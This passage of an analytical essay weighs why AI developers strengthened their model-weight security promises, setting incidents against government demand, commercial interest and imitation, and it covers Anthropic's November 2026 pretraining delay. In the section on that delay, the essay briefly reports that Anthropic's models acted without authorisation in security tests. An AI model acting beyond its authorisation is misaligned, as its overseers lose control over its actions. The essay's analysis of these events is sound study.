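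Commercial interest is also a better explanation for stronger security than for public promises about it. A company can protect its property without publishing anything, and a published promise gives critics a standard to judge the company by. Publishing makes more commercial sense if customers, recruits or officials reward it.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition encourages AI companies to take up responsible practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen customers and the media have a similar effect at times.

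Amodei has recruited for the company since it began, so this is first-hand testimony, but he doesn't say that weight security was ever one of the practices. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since it justifies building dangerous technology to influence rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

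The frameworks provide firmer evidence of imitation. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's first policy as a source for its general approach, and Anthropic later wrote in version 2.0 that it hoped its policy would be a prototype for other companies. But the two companies' different standards for weapons-related models suggest that Google DeepMind copied the idea of thresholds more than their strictness.

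### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic delayed training a model partly to improve weight security, and by its own account no theft prompted the delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to raise the standard of both the protection of the weights and the model's alignment, which is how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said the delay was not due to any incident, or even to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred".

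*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if progress was too slow by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models was a separate step, taken because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

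Amodei called the six-week pause very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't check. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

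Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. Its shares had started trading that month, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe developer. The shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. The six-week delay was therefore less of a commercial sacrifice than its length suggests, though the rise doesn't prove that Anthropic expected investors to approve.

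The denial of an incident is fairly credible, because a newly listed company whose chief executive lied about one would risk lawsuits from its investors. Anthropic had also already shown it would cite incidents as the reason for a pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the summer the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models acted without authorisation in security tests. OpenAI had done much the same after the Hugging Face breach.

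But the denial covers only the immediate trigger. In its August post, Anthropic wrote that the July incidents made better cybersecurity even more urgent than it had believed, and that it was "redoubling" its efforts. Those efforts were presumably still going on in November, and the summer's events could have shaped what the company then considered an acceptable standard, even though nothing new had happened.

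The delay shows that a developer can decide to protect its weights better without anyone having stolen them. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic and others would have strengthened their promises in 2023 and 2024 anyway, but only modestly, because by 2026 the models were far more capable and the political pressure was much greater.

### How much does silence count?

Someone who thinks the incidents led to the stronger promises could reply to all these explanations that companies would leave the incidents out of their policies even if they had mattered a great deal. Google had a legal reason to do so in the Ding case, because the charges depended on it having protected its secrets reasonably well. If Google DeepMind had written in 2024 or 2025 that the theft had exposed loose controls, the defence could have used that statement at trial.

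Companies also have a security reason not to disclose which weakness an intruder used, because the details may help the next intruder, especially if the repair is slow or other systems share the flaw. And a company that sells to banks and governments would rather describe its security as foresight than as a lesson from a break-in.

An incident can also influence a company's promises without being mentioned in the final text. It might lead a finance department to approve a request it had refused the year before, or lead a company to hire a security chief who then proposes stricter rules for general reasons. Clinton's hiring is probably not an example. He had been at Anthropic for nine months when VentureBeat published its interview in December 2023, so he arrived around March, the month of the LLaMA leak, and the company must have been recruiting him before then.

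Incidents can also lead to stronger promises indirectly, through pressure from politicians. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta because of the leak. After the incidents of 2026, Representative Casar's office sent Anthropic a letter complaining that the earliest one had gone undetected for about three months. The letter adds that Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic later promises better monitoring to satisfy Congress, it could truthfully give government expectations as its reason, even though the incidents prompted those expectations.

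A company's silence about an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident had no influence, but how weak depends on how likely the company was to speak. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that someone sees a 50% chance that an incident influenced a policy and assumes the company would never name an incident that had no influence. If the company would keep quiet about an influential incident 90% of the time, its silence should lower the estimate only to about 47%. If it would keep quiet just 30% of the time, its silence should lower the estimate to about 23%.

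An outsider can infer almost nothing from OpenAI's silence about its own secret breach, or from Google's silence about Ding during his prosecution. Anthropic's silence about the LLaMA leak is more informative, because the leak was public, it had happened to a rival, and mentioning it would have done Anthropic little harm beyond seeming impolite. In 2026 Anthropic did name a rival's failure, writing that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's own investigation and made clear that it needed to harden its test environments. Developers can evidently cite another company's trouble when it changes what they do. But that was a period of unusual openness, and Anthropic might have been more reserved in 2023.

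Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy is a borderline case. The company promised to rehearse its response to "a security incident involving model weights", so it was thinking about such incidents in general, but it didn't mention any that had happened.

Legal caution and embarrassment would explain why a policy doesn't mention an incident, whether or not the incident influenced the policy. They are good reasons not to dismiss the breach at OpenAI or the theft at Google, but they aren't evidence that either one changed a promise.

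### What would separate the explanations?

Each explanation predicts something different about the order and content of decisions inside a company, and the public can check only some of it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Spending or access rules change soon after the company learns of it and address the weakness it exposed, even for models below the thresholds | Dates of the incidents and policies, and some employees' accounts, but no budgets or drafts from 2023 and 2024 |
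| Government demand | Companies publish just before official deadlines, and drafts refer to them | Publication dates, and acknowledgements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Expected capability | Protection rises when tests show a more dangerous model | Anthropic's account of activating ASL-3 |
| Commercial interest | Protection follows the value of the model, whether or not it is dangerous | General statements about intellectual property |
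| Imitation | A company adopts a measure soon after a rival announces it or recruits ask about it | Policies that acknowledge a rival's, and Amodei's recollections |

Dated drafts of the promises would be the most useful missing evidence. A draft that contained a measure before an incident would show that the incident wasn't the reason for including it. If the measure first appeared in the next draft after the incident, and a covering note mentioned the incident, the note would document the link even if the company had removed the reference before publication.

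Records of access systems would help nearly as much, because they could show, for example, when OpenAI began requiring several people to approve access to stored weights. If the rule dated from May 2023, shortly after executives told the staff about the breach, the breach would become a much better explanation. Requests for security funding could also show whether the breach affected budgets, if the reasons for the requests were recorded.

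Court cases have made a few of these records public. The Ding trial revealed a good deal about how Google controlled and monitored access to its designs. It did not cover how Google DeepMind wrote its framework, because that was irrelevant to whether Ding was guilty.

Outside evaluators may leave a better record of later decisions. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has given METR and other organisations "employee-like access", so they might see why the company changes a rule at the time it does so. But that arrangement began only in autumn 2026, too late to cover the promises of 2023 and 2024. The best remaining witnesses to those promises are the people who drafted them, and few have said publicly which events they had in mind.
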